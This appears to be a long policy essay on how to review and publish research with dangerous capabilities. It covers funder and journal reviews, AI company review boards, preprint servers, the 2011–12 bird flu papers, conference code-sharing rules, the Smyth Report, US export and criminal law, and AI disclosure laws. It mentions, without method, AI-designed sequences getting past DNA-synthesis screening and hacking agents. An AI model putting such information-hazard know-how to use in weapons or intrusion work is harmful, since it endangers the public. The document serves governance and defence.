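A funder can turn down a dangerous project before anyone has built something that could leak. NTI launched the Bio Funders Compact in 2024 to persuade governments, foundations and investors to review biosecurity before they award money. At the National Academies workshop, Yassif said these reviews can catch risks before research begins, especially outside the United States. She acknowledged that the reviews still have significant gaps, particularly for computational work.

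Funders may not know what to look for. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which both funds and builds biological models, told the National Academies workshop that the researchers building a system can analyse its risks better than a funder. Brase expected government funders to ask research institutions for guidance. But Imperiale pointed out that researchers are optimistic about their own work and often unaware of the risks. He said that, like most biologists, he hadn't heard of the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined a government advisory board on biosecurity. If funders rely on institutions, which rely on researchers in turn, the people who most want the project to go ahead end up reviewing it.

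*Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) suggests using registered reports, which some journals already offer. The journal reviews a paper's introduction and methods before the work begins. If it accepts them, it promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results reasonably. An editor could send a risky plan to a biosecurity expert along with the ordinary reviewers. The expert could suggest a safer experiment, recommend leaving certain details out of the paper, or advise against doing the work.

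Smith and Sandbrink admit that this format suits studies that test a hypothesis, while risky biology more often involves exploring or building tools. Work on most AI systems does too. A team may not know when it starts building an agent which tools the agent will have, so it needs another review when the design changes. RAND's forms include a review partway through the project. Smith and Sandbrink also leave open whether the expert's report should be public, because a good argument against doing a study may explain how to misuse it.

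Grant terms can conflict with a later decision to withhold dangerous material. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, describes a hypothetical team that realises halfway through a project that publishing parts of it would be dangerous, although its funding depends on publishing everything. A funder could prevent this conflict by writing an exception into the grant and naming someone outside the team to approve its use.

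### Six recommendations for AI research

*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (Partnership on AI, 2021) sets out a broader plan, with two recommendations for each of three groups.

- Researchers should report more in their papers, including the purpose of the work, its likely consequences and the computing power it used. They should also make it normal to discuss consequences with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review consequences earlier in a project, and commend people who identify possible harms.
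- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers assess how well a paper discusses its consequences. They should also set up a separate review of the risk itself.

Under the last two recommendations, peer reviewers would judge only whether the authors had thought seriously about harm, much as they judge whether the authors know the earlier literature. A separate panel from several disciplines would decide what to do about a dangerous paper, for example by cutting details or restricting the code to approved people. Partnership on AI wants to separate these jobs because judging consequences takes different expertise from judging scientific merit. It also warns against relying only on the risks the authors list, because authors who expect an honest account to get their paper rejected may hide the most serious risks.

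This division seems right, but the panel needs reviewers. Partnership on AI acknowledges that AI conferences already struggle to find enough of them and proposes a shared database of experts. It also worries that a team that has completed a review may stop looking for risks the review missed.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposes stricter requirements for papers that peer reviewers judge to be riskier. This would save effort on harmless work, but it relies on the first reviewers to recognise a dangerous paper.

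### Review boards inside AI companies

Companies that build the most capable systems can review a paper before any outsider sees it. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each of these companies set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams.

In an example from Wasil and colleagues, a board of five volunteers from these teams reads a paper's abstract and skims the relevant sections. If the volunteers see no serious risk, they exempt the paper from full review. Otherwise they read all of it, consider the short-term and long-term consequences of publishing it, and write to the company's leaders. They can recommend publishing the paper as it is, withholding it or making changes first, such as removing details of how the company trained the model.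 A deadline of perhaps two weeks would keep the board from holding up research. Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten major decisions to need a full review, based on how much AI companies were publishing at the time.

They encourage researchers to approach the board early, particularly before a large training run. The board could then influence which project the team pursues as well as what the team publishes.

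The board's main weakness is that its members work for the company. Wasil and colleagues warn that a member who knows the leaders are excited about a release might fear retaliation for opposing it. They let each company decide whether the board's decisions are binding, and expect the board to consider corporate interests alongside catastrophic risks. A board that can only advise, and whose advice stays secret, could make a company look cautious without changing much about what it releases. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation might eventually run the board, which would help with both problems.

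They also propose "responsive release" for findings a company decides to hold back. The researchers write the paper, time-stamp it and store it in an encrypted repository with a short explanation of why they didn't publish. If another team publishes something similar, the researchers release their paper to show that they had the result earlier. If nobody does within a set time, they can publish anyway. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as an anagram, a precursor of the hash commitment.

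This gives researchers some credit for waiting, although they would probably have to share citations with the team that published first. But the board should compare the stored paper with the other team's before releasing it, because the stored paper may contain a setting or a shortcut that the new one lacks.

Universities rarely have an equivalent. Their institutional review boards protect research participants, not people who might later be harmed by misuse of the results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has begun extending its dual-use reviews from experiments to computational research, but Brase told the National Academies workshop that the lab lacked the tools and policies to make these decisions consistently.

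### Preprint servers

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before journal review. Once a server has posted the full methods, a journal can still reject the paper or cut the details from its own version, but neither does much to stop an attacker.

Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers screened submissions in some way before posting them. They also compare the public policies of three servers that biologists use. medRxiv, which covers medicine, screened for material that could endanger the public, including dual-use studies. It had declined work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but began accepting papers on the COVID-19 virus because researchers needed the results quickly. bioRxiv screened for biosecurity risks, but Smith and Sandbrink found several papers on engineering viruses there and concluded that its standard was fairly permissive.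 arXiv didn't mention safety, security or dual use when explaining its moderation.

That comparison dates from 2022, so the policies may have changed. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the National Academies workshop in 2025 that bioRxiv and medRxiv scrutinise papers more closely as the apparent risk rises, but he wanted more resources and a clearer process for recognising what to worry about. The gap at arXiv matters most for AI, because AI researchers routinely post papers there.

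Smith and Sandbrink know of at least one paper that bioRxiv refused over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv. They propose that if one preprint server flags a paper, the others should agree not to post it until experts have reviewed it. There are only a few large servers, so this would be much easier to organise than an agreement among thousands of journals. But one overcautious screener could mistakenly keep a harmless paper off every server, so the servers would need a quick appeal process.

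### What journals do in practice

After the bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to give papers with dual-use concerns an extra review by a diverse group of experts. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop in April 2025 that the society had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity but had asked for changes.

The committee may be effective even if it has rejected no papers. Changing a paper may be enough to make it safe, and researchers with the most worrying papers may avoid journals that have such a committee. The number of papers the committee examined, and what it asked authors to remove, would be better evidence of its effectiveness.

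Other journals seem to behave similarly. *COVID-19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* reports that journals hardly ever reject papers on these grounds. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) reports that only a minority of life science journals have written policies for assessing dual-use risks. The best-known disputes, including those over rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus and synthesising horsepox (a relative of smallpox), ended in publication.

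Journals sometimes publish a finding without its most sensitive data. In the botulinum case, editors and authors consulted several parts of the US government, and the published papers left out the toxin's gene sequence.

*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that institutions and journals review high-risk manuscripts before authors formally submit them. It also recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies agree in advance on when to omit methods or delay their publication. Without such an agreement, each editor has to invent a standard while the authors wait.

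### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in the United States each submitted a paper on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier's went to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. By then Fouchier had described his result at a scientific meeting in Malta.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that both journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the government to give the omitted details to the scientists and health officials who needed them, for example to recognise dangerous changes in viruses from infected birds.

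*Science* had said that its decision would depend heavily on a government plan for giving responsible scientists access to the methods. No system existed for deciding who qualified or for sending them the details securely, and officials didn't manage to create one in the months that followed. So the journals had to choose between giving the methods to everyone and giving them to almost no one.

In February 2012, participants at a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new information. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

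People still disagree about whether the journals disregarded the board's original advice. Imperiale, who was on the board, told the National Academies workshop that the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health did not heed it. Partnership on AI points out that because the board reversed itself, it is unclear whether the journals would have followed the first recommendation. The second account seems fairer to the journals, because they held the papers back for months and the board changed its advice before they published.

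Partnership on AI suggests that the AI community consider creating an advisory board like the NSABB. It notes that the NSABB is a US body, so other countries would need their own. An AI board would also need a way to share withheld methods before it first recommended withholding any. The Paraphrase Project had arranged access through IBBIS by the time its paper came out in 2025, so *Science* had a way to share withheld methods that it had lacked in 2012.

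### US government rules since May 2025

The bird flu dispute led to new US policies on dual-use research. According to Smith and Sandbrink, these covered only work on 15 dangerous agents and toxins at federally funded institutions. In 2024 the government issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

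President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before that policy was due to take effect. The order ended federal funding in certain countries for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or help it spread. It also called for a pause in other federally funded projects of this kind until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

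The order also called for stronger penalties, including up to five years without federal life science grants for a researcher or institution that breaks the rules. It called for a separate strategy for research without federal money, with proposals for legislation where the government lacked authority.

A paper that only describes a protein-design model would probably fall outside the order's definition, which covers research on an infectious agent or toxin, but testing the model's designs on a dangerous virus may be covered. A team with federal funding should ask its institution in writing which policy applies, both before it begins such tests and before it publishes. Being outside the policy doesn't show that a paper is safe, because the government wrote these rules mainly for laboratory experiments.

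### Conferences that ask for code

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which increasingly expect authors to share artefacts. NeurIPS and ICML are two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and USENIX Security is a leading computer security conference. The three conferences' 2026 rules differ widely in how much they allow authors to withhold.

| Conference | What authors have to share | Room for withholding |
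|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | Some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the result | Code is optional, and limited access to a model can be enough |
| NeurIPS, Evaluations & Datasets track | New datasets, and code if the main contribution is a reusable program | Restricted access to datasets, under strict conditions |
| USENIX Security | All artefacts, publicly and permanently | Authors can justify withholding an item; reviewers decide |

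The NeurIPS main track is the easiest of these venues for a team whose system has dangerous capabilities. Under its paper checklist, reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code, unless code is central to the contribution. If the authors keep a model closed, other researchers should still have some way to check the results. The checklist also asks what safeguards the authors have put in place before releasing anything with a high risk of misuse.

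Any NeurIPS reviewer can flag a paper for ethics review. According to the NeurIPS handbook, the ethics reviewers comment but can't reject the paper, though the program chairs can in extreme cases. Partnership on AI recommended a similar separate review, but at NeurIPS the ordinary reviewers consider the ethics comments when they judge the paper.

Under the same handbook, NeurIPS publishes the reviews of each accepted paper and the discussion with its authors. A reviewer who explains exactly how someone could misuse a withheld component might therefore help an attacker more than the paper does. Authors and reviewers should ask the program chairs for a private channel before they discuss an information hazard in that much detail.

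The conflict is greatest in the NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets track. Suppose a team builds a test environment, including working attacks, to measure how well AI agents break into computer networks. The call for papers requires authors to submit the code for such an environment for review and make it public by the deadline for the final version. If they don't comply, the conference can reject the paper without a full review.

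The NeurIPS (2026) FAQ makes an exception for datasets, whose authors can require users to register if this is necessary for the public good and an established system already exists. The system must be open to a large section of the public, give access quickly, and be guaranteed maintenance for many years. The FAQ's example is PhysioNet, a source of medical data that admits anyone who learns and accepts its rules. This protects patients' privacy reasonably well, but wouldn't keep out an attacker willing to take a short course. Stricter systems, such as NTI's highest access level, would probably not be open to enough of the public to qualify.

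Neither document gives a similar exception for code. The team could keep some of its test data private, but NeurIPS expects the public portion to be the paper's main contribution. It could also write a main-track paper about what it learned rather than the environment itself. It would have to choose a track before submitting, because NeurIPS doesn't let authors switch.

USENIX Security is stricter by default but has a better exemption. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, a conditionally accepted paper can lose its place if its authors don't share their artefacts. But its call for artefacts lists licensing restrictions, confidentiality agreements and ethical concerns as possible reasons for withholding something, and gives exploits for unpatched flaws as an example. Authors still have to share everything else.

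Authors who want to withhold an artefact make their case in an appendix on open science when they submit the paper. According to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, if the reviewers don't accept the justification, the authors must share the artefact or the conference will reject the paper. The USENIX instructions for final papers allow one page for this appendix and another for ethics, which is enough for a good withholding statement.

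This procedure makes authors defend each omission to someone who can disagree. It works best for a single software flaw, where reviewers can understand why the exploit has to wait for a patch. Omissions are harder to defend for a general hacking agent, because no patch will remove the agent's abilities. If the reviewers are unconvinced, the authors have to choose between getting published and following their own judgement of the danger. They can reduce this risk by asking the chairs before they submit, as USENIX advises in cases of doubt.

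ICML's published standards focus more on explaining risks. In its *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work and to give reasons for their decisions, and it encourages them to suggest ways to reduce those risks. The impact statement doesn't count towards the eight-page limit, so authors don't need to cut the discussion for space. In past years ICML has encouraged but not required authors to submit code.

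### How the most cautious reviewer wins

Diggans told the National Academies workshop that reviewers of the Twist and Microsoft pilot report tended to judge it by their own tolerance for risk. When authors keep cutting until nobody objects, the most cautious reviewer effectively decides what stays.

More reviewers can make this worse. Suppose a draft has 20 harmless passages and each reviewer mistakenly objects to any given passage 10% of the time. If the authors remove everything that anyone objects to, the chance that a passage survives n independent reviewers is

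0.9^n

The authors would cut about four harmless passages with two reviewers and about 13 with ten, even though each reviewer judges 90% of the harmless passages correctly. Real reviewers often object to the same things, so the authors would cut fewer than this, but the number would still grow with each new reviewer.

A majority vote would keep most of those passages, but it could overrule the only reviewer who recognises a dangerous trick. It seems better to ask anyone who objects to explain who could use the passage and what it would let them do. An editor or chair can decide after hearing the authors' reply. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards so that reviewers "don't talk past each other". Such a vocabulary would also make it easier to tell a specific objection from general unease.

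### Why EvolutionaryScale's reviewers agreed

Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that EvolutionaryScale's outside reviewers may have agreed easily because the company had asked them to focus on immediate risks. But their review differed from the Twist and Microsoft review in other ways that could also explain why they agreed easily.

EvolutionaryScale's reviewers used structured criteria to judge whether a model made harm more likely or lowered the barriers to misuse, and whether the benefits of release outweighed the risks. The company also had a list of possible safeguards, such as filtering sequences or limiting access to approved partners, so a reviewer with a concern could recommend one of these instead of asking for another deletion.

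EvolutionaryScale's subject was probably easier too, because it was releasing a general protein model whose training data it had already filtered. Twist and Microsoft were describing how AI had got past a defence that DNA companies were still using, so almost any useful detail about the weakness could also help an attacker.

Two cases can't show which difference mattered most. A journal could find out more by planting problems in a harmless practice paper and giving it to two panels. One panel would get structured criteria, and the other would get only a general request to look for risks. If members of the first panel agreed with each other more often, the journal would still need to check whether they caught the planted problems.

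### How the least cautious author wins

Within one review, a single cautious person can remove too much. Across a whole field, a single careless team can release what everyone else held back. Suppose ten teams independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If nine teams withhold a dangerous method, a tenth that finds it can still publish it. Nick Bostrom and colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse, and Wasil and colleagues apply it to AI companies with different safety standards. A team's own opinion, however sincere, is therefore a poor basis for releasing something other teams may have decided to withhold. Before publishing, the team should ask an outside expert whether anyone else has found the same method and withheld it.

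Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that some researchers might try one journal after another until one agreed to publish. If each of five journals independently has an 80% chance of refusing a dangerous paper, the chance that all five refuse it is only about 33%. Journals could reduce this risk by asking authors whether another journal has refused the paper on biosecurity grounds, although a dishonest author could conceal a refusal.

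Gitter told the National Academies workshop that many people building biological AI tools don't care about publications and post their models and results on their own websites. Journal and conference rules don't apply to these developers, but those of funders, employers and hosting platforms might.

Secrecy can also hide bad research. Smith and Sandbrink warn that researchers with fabricated or badly documented data could invent a security concern to avoid sharing it. So even when a reviewer agrees that material should stay private, the reviewer or someone else qualified still needs to check it.

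Imperiale considered the publication stage "way too late" to stop a dangerous result, and added that most people doing such reviews don't really know what the concerns are. By then, the authors have spent years on the project, need the paper for their careers and may already have presented the work. Early review can't predict everything a system will be able to do, so the team needs another review before release. But a funder or employer that agreed on a release plan in advance can hold the authors to it, while an editor seeing the paper for the first time can only reject it or ask for changes.

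## What the law forbids, permits and requires

US law lets most civilian researchers publish a dangerously capable AI system in full. The main exceptions cover nuclear weapons data, military technology and teaching weapon-making to help someone commit a crime. Separate laws now require the largest AI companies to publish safety documents, and those laws set conditions on what the companies may leave out. Written rules on which facts a public description may include date back to the atomic bomb.

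### The criteria for the Smyth Report

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the US government published an account of how it had built the atomic bomb, written by Henry DeWolf Smyth, chairman of Princeton's physics department. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, describes two reasons for publishing it. The project's scientific leaders thought citizens needed some basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to show about 500,000 former workers exactly what they could talk about. They could discuss anything in the report, but could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act for revealing anything else. In a piece published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, Smyth later remarked that the idea had support both from people who wanted to release as much as possible and from those who wanted to release as little as possible.

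Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, wrote the rules for what could go in. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, each piece of information had to pass three tests, and there were two ways to pass each one.

| Test | One way to pass | The other way |
|---|---|---|
| Is it worth telling? | It is important for understanding the project as a whole | It is of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists |
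| Is it already within reach? | Competent scientists generally know it | They could deduce or guess it from what they know, including that the project succeeded |
| Would it help someone make a bomb? | It has no real bearing on making one | Fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year |

The wording of the rules is ambiguous. Quist prints "or" before the third test but explains that all three applied, while Wellerstein treats the last two as alternatives. A new discovery with no bearing on bombs would stay secret if all three tests applied, but would be released if the last two were alternatives.

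The college laboratory test is the most useful part for authors today, because it specifies who is trying to rediscover the information, with what equipment and for how long. Smyth and Tolman used it as a thought experiment, but a team can run a version of it by giving its draft to coding agents.

*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein 2012) describes the editing of the chapter on the laboratory that designed the bomb. Smyth had already left nearly all the numerical constants out of the first draft. The reviewers kept the nuclear physics and a general statement of the weapon-design problem, but cut the approaches to solving it, along with the metallurgy and some of the chemistry. The report's account of separating uranium likewise explains the principle and the basic calculations and hints at a serious corrosion problem, but doesn't reveal how the engineers solved it. Both accounts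 describe functions and some of the parts, but omit the settings and the practical tricks.

Groves also wanted more people named in the report because he worried that scientists who felt overlooked would give away secrets while claiming credit. A modern team has the same problem if a junior researcher built the part it withholds, and can address it by crediting that person's work in the paper.

The Smyth Report did not tell readers what it left out, so a chapter could look complete to anyone outside the field. Wellerstein credits the historian Rebecca Press Schwartz with showing that the report's emphasis on physics led later histories of the bomb to play down the work of chemists and engineers. Chemists sent Smyth angry letters for years. A statement that material had been withheld would have prevented some of this, although a detailed list of the gaps would also have shown a rival which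 problems to work on.

In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a wider policy. Tolman's committee, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought there were probably good reasons for secrecy if war was likely within five or ten years, but that secrecy would badly weaken the country over twenty. The committee considered and rejected a rule favouring the release of information that nobody could keep secret anyway. It also advised against distributing its own declassification guide in full, because that would give an overall picture of the project. Authors who list the steps between their paper and a plausible harm should guard the list for the same reason.

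Congress then passed a much broader rule, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" unless a commission decided that publishing them would do no harm. That definition covers general explanations as well as blueprints.

### An article about the hydrogen bomb

The best-known attempt to stop an American publication from printing technical information came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print Howard Morland's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and a federal judge blocked the article.

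In *United States v. Progressive*, the judge doubted that Morland's article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he blocked publication because the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster. The ruling depended on whether the article could help a capable reader, so describing a design rather than giving instructions did not exempt it.

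The case is a weak precedent. The government dropped it about six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article that November. No appeals court decided whether the order was constitutional. The judge also relied on a statute about nuclear weapons, which would not apply to a paper about a chemistry agent.

### How export rules treat a description

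Two sets of US export regulations distinguish more clearly between descriptions and instructions. The State Department's arms rules cover items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the commercial rules, which cover many civilian and dual-use items. Under both, emailing a file abroad or showing it to a foreign citizen in an American laboratory can count as an export.

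The arms rules restrict "technical data", which eCFR's *Technical data* defines to include information required to design, make, assemble, operate or repair a military item, such as blueprints, plans and instructions. The definition excludes principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, basic marketing information about an item's purpose, and "general system descriptions". This is about as close as US law comes to separating a design description from an actionable procedure, but the definition doesn't explain how general a description has to be to be excluded.

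The commercial rules restrict "technology", which BIS defines as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing, using, installing or repairing an item. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes "non-proprietary system descriptions", published material and the results of fundamental research. Whether material covered by the rules needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it.

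The next table applies both definitions to the seven levels of detail. It assumes that the system is on the relevant control list and that nobody has published the material. The middle rows depend on interpretation, and a licensing officer might classify them differently.

| Level of detail | Arms rules | Commercial rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that it works | Outside | Outside |
| Function | Outside, as a general description | Outside, if not proprietary |
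| Parts and connections | Outside while general; detailed drawings and plans are inside | Outside as a system description, if not proprietary |
| Algorithm | Inside if the design requires it, unless it is commonly taught | Inside if necessary to develop the system |
| Settings, prompts and data | Inside if required to build or operate the system | Inside if necessary to develop or use it |
| Code or weights | Software directly related to a military item is inside; the definition does not mention weights | Code is inside, as software; weights are less clear |
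| Physical protocol | Inside, as instructions | Inside if necessary to produce or use it |

The commercial rules largely drop the distinction once material is published. Material that anyone can get and pass on freely counts as "published", and the rules no longer apply to it, even if it is a complete protocol. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign editor or reviewer also counts as publishing if the authors intend to make it public on acceptance. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) once included a question-and-answer section stating that a researcher needed no licence to send a paper to a publisher abroad.

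There are two exceptions. Some encryption software stays under control after publication. So do certain firearm files posted online, if they are "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, according to eCFR's *Published*. The firearm exception depends on whether a machine can run the file, which is also a good test for an AI team sorting its artefacts. It covers the file that makes a gun part, but not a written account of how the part works.

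The arms rules are riskier for authors. In 2013 the State Department ordered the group Defense Distributed to take printable gun designs off its website, saying that posting them might be an unlicensed export. The rules also have only a narrow exemption for fundamental research. As Stony Brook University quotes it, it covers research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a company laboratory can't rely on it.

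### When withholding creates a legal duty

The commercial rules can be stricter for cautious authors than for those who publish everything. BIS notes that the regulations can apply to technology or software once a researcher or institution decides to keep it restricted. A team that planned to publish its code needed no licence, but it may need one if it withholds the code for safety and then sends it to an approved scientist abroad.

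A hacking agent is a plausible example, because Commerce's control list includes some software for generating and delivering intrusion tools. A university team could post such an agent publicly without breaking Commerce's export rules, yet need legal advice before giving it to one trusted colleague in another country, although some exports of this kind qualify for a licence exception. The rules make sense if their purpose is to protect open science and control proprietary technology, but they don't seem to have been written for researchers who withhold their work for safety reasons.

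The exclusion for manuscripts covers material that the authors intend to make public, so it probably doesn't cover a confidential appendix of withheld prompts. Authors should check before they send one to a foreign peer reviewer.

A team keeps the fundamental research exclusion when a research sponsor checks its paper for the sponsor's own proprietary information, or when the team volunteers for US government review and follows the result. If publication is restricted temporarily, the material qualifies again once the restrictions expire. The listed exceptions don't include a grant that lets a private foundation veto publication because of an information hazard, so the team should ask its export control office about such a clause before signing.

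This wording dates from August 2026. The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November amended the same parts of the regulations, mainly to deal with chips and data centres, so a team that depends on an exact phrase should look up the current text.

### Source code and model weights

Two lawsuits over encryption established that source code can be speech, but they did not rule out all restrictions on it. In one, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written without getting a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that programmers use source code to express ideas. It ruled against the licensing system because the system gave officials too much discretion and the courts too little oversight. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

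Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials decided that he could export a printed chapter of his book freely but needed a licence to export the programs in electronic form. In 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It also said courts could consider what the code does when a computer runs it, and sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid. The US Bureau of Industry and Security still exempts a printed book of encryption source code while controlling some electronic copies of the same code.

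Neither court considered model weights. The argument for protecting weights is weaker than the one for protecting code, because a programmer can learn an idea by reading code, but hardly anyone learns one by reading billions of numbers. Still, a researcher who publishes weights may be communicating a scientific result in the only form that lets others check it.

Export policy on weights has changed repeatedly. In January 2025 BIS added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The control exempted models whose weights were already widely available, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the rule "has never been enforced". In November 2026 the government removed the entry for weights from the control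 list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The most advanced closed models may still be controlled despite the removal of that entry. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a Commerce Department letter from June that extends controls to advanced AI models themselves and treats remote access through an API as a "release". The law firm notes that the letter doesn't identify which controlled items these models are supposedly necessary to develop or produce.

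That approach could affect managed access if the department keeps to it. Carter and Butchello recommend lighter checks for API users, but under the letter, letting a foreign scientist query a model counts as a release. A company with such a model should check whether the letter is still in force and applies to it before admitting users abroad. The exclusion for published software probably covers a university team that publishes a small model openly.

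### Why intent matters more than detail

Criminal law and lawsuits for damages depend much more on what the publisher meant to do. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual from Paladin Press. The victims' families sued the publisher. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not automatically protect Paladin, and let the case go to trial. The parties settled before trial.

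For the purposes of its request to end the case early, Paladin made the unusual concession that it had intended criminals to use the book and had known they would. The court also gave weight to the book's detailed steps and its encouragement of murder. But it suggested that a publisher who merely foresees misuse would be in a different position. That distinction protects most scientific authors, who can usually foresee some misuse of their work but do not want it to happen.

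Congress passed a criminal law on the subject in 1999. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), prosecutors have to prove three things:

- The person taught or demonstrated how to make or use a weapon, or distributed information about making or using one.
- The weapon was an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, a term that includes chemical and biological weapons.
- The person intended the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or gave it to someone while knowing that the recipient intended to use it for one.

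The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The law covers information about a weapon "in whole or in part", so leaving out some steps is no defence. A chemist who publishes a complete method for honest reasons does not commit the crime, but someone who sends a single missing setting to a known terrorist can. If a paper includes steps that would help an attacker but that no scientist would need, a prosecutor could still use them as evidence that the author had a criminal purpose.

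For a paper that anyone can read, prosecutors would normally have to prove that the author intended a crime, because the author did not know any particular reader's plans. But a researcher who privately sends withheld material to an applicant who has revealed a plan to hurt people may be guilty even without sharing that aim. Teams should therefore keep records of what applicants tell them and stop answering questions as soon as an applicant reveals such a plan.

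This law would usually not cover a hacking agent, since most attack software is not one of the weapons it lists. Other laws punish people who break into computers or help someone else do it.

### What large developers have to publish

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires some companies to publish information about dangerous capabilities. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those that, combined with their affiliates, have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. In Europe, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models.

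| | California's SB 53 | EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer discloses | A public report on each new model; developers above the revenue threshold also publish a safety framework and summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the reports | A full framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| What it may remove from the public version | Material whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | Material that would weaken safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information |
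| What it must keep | The unredacted information, for five years | Safety and security documentation, for at least ten years |

Neither requires a company to publish its code, weights or training method. A developer can meet its duties by explaining, in effect, what its system does, what the risks are and how it tested for them.

California also requires developers to describe the character of each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as possible without revealing the protected information. That goes further than METR's agreement with Anthropic, which let METR report whether its findings depended on redacted material. But a company can cite trade secrets as readily as public safety, and it doesn't have to send the state an unredacted copy. The European arrangement gives a regulator the full report and the public a shorter one. It is better suited to information that is dangerous to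 publish but should be checked independently, provided the regulator has enough experts to read it.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made large developers publish a redacted safety protocol, show the attorney general a fuller copy on request, and keep the unredacted protocol until five years after they stopped deploying the model. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. One remaining difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, while California generally allows 15 days.

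### What an academic author still has to decide

These disclosure laws will hardly ever apply to a university laboratory. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly 140 million dollars, assuming an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs 2 dollars an hour. Coscientist's developers did not train a model. The AI Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

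Suppose a US university team builds a hacking agent on top of a commercial model, without classified information or government restrictions on publication. As long as the agent is not a military item and the team has no criminal purpose, it could probably publish every prompt and tool tomorrow without breaking any of the rules described here. It could also lawfully publish nothing. (A biology team would have to check its funding conditions as well.)

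No provision specifies how much uplift is too much, or whether papers that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. A conference can reject the paper because its code was withheld, even if the team had a good reason. If an outsider rebuilds the agent from the paper and uses it in an attack, the victims might sue, and courts have said little about how careful a well-meaning author has to be. A risk assessment written before publication would at least help the team show what it knew and why it made its choices.
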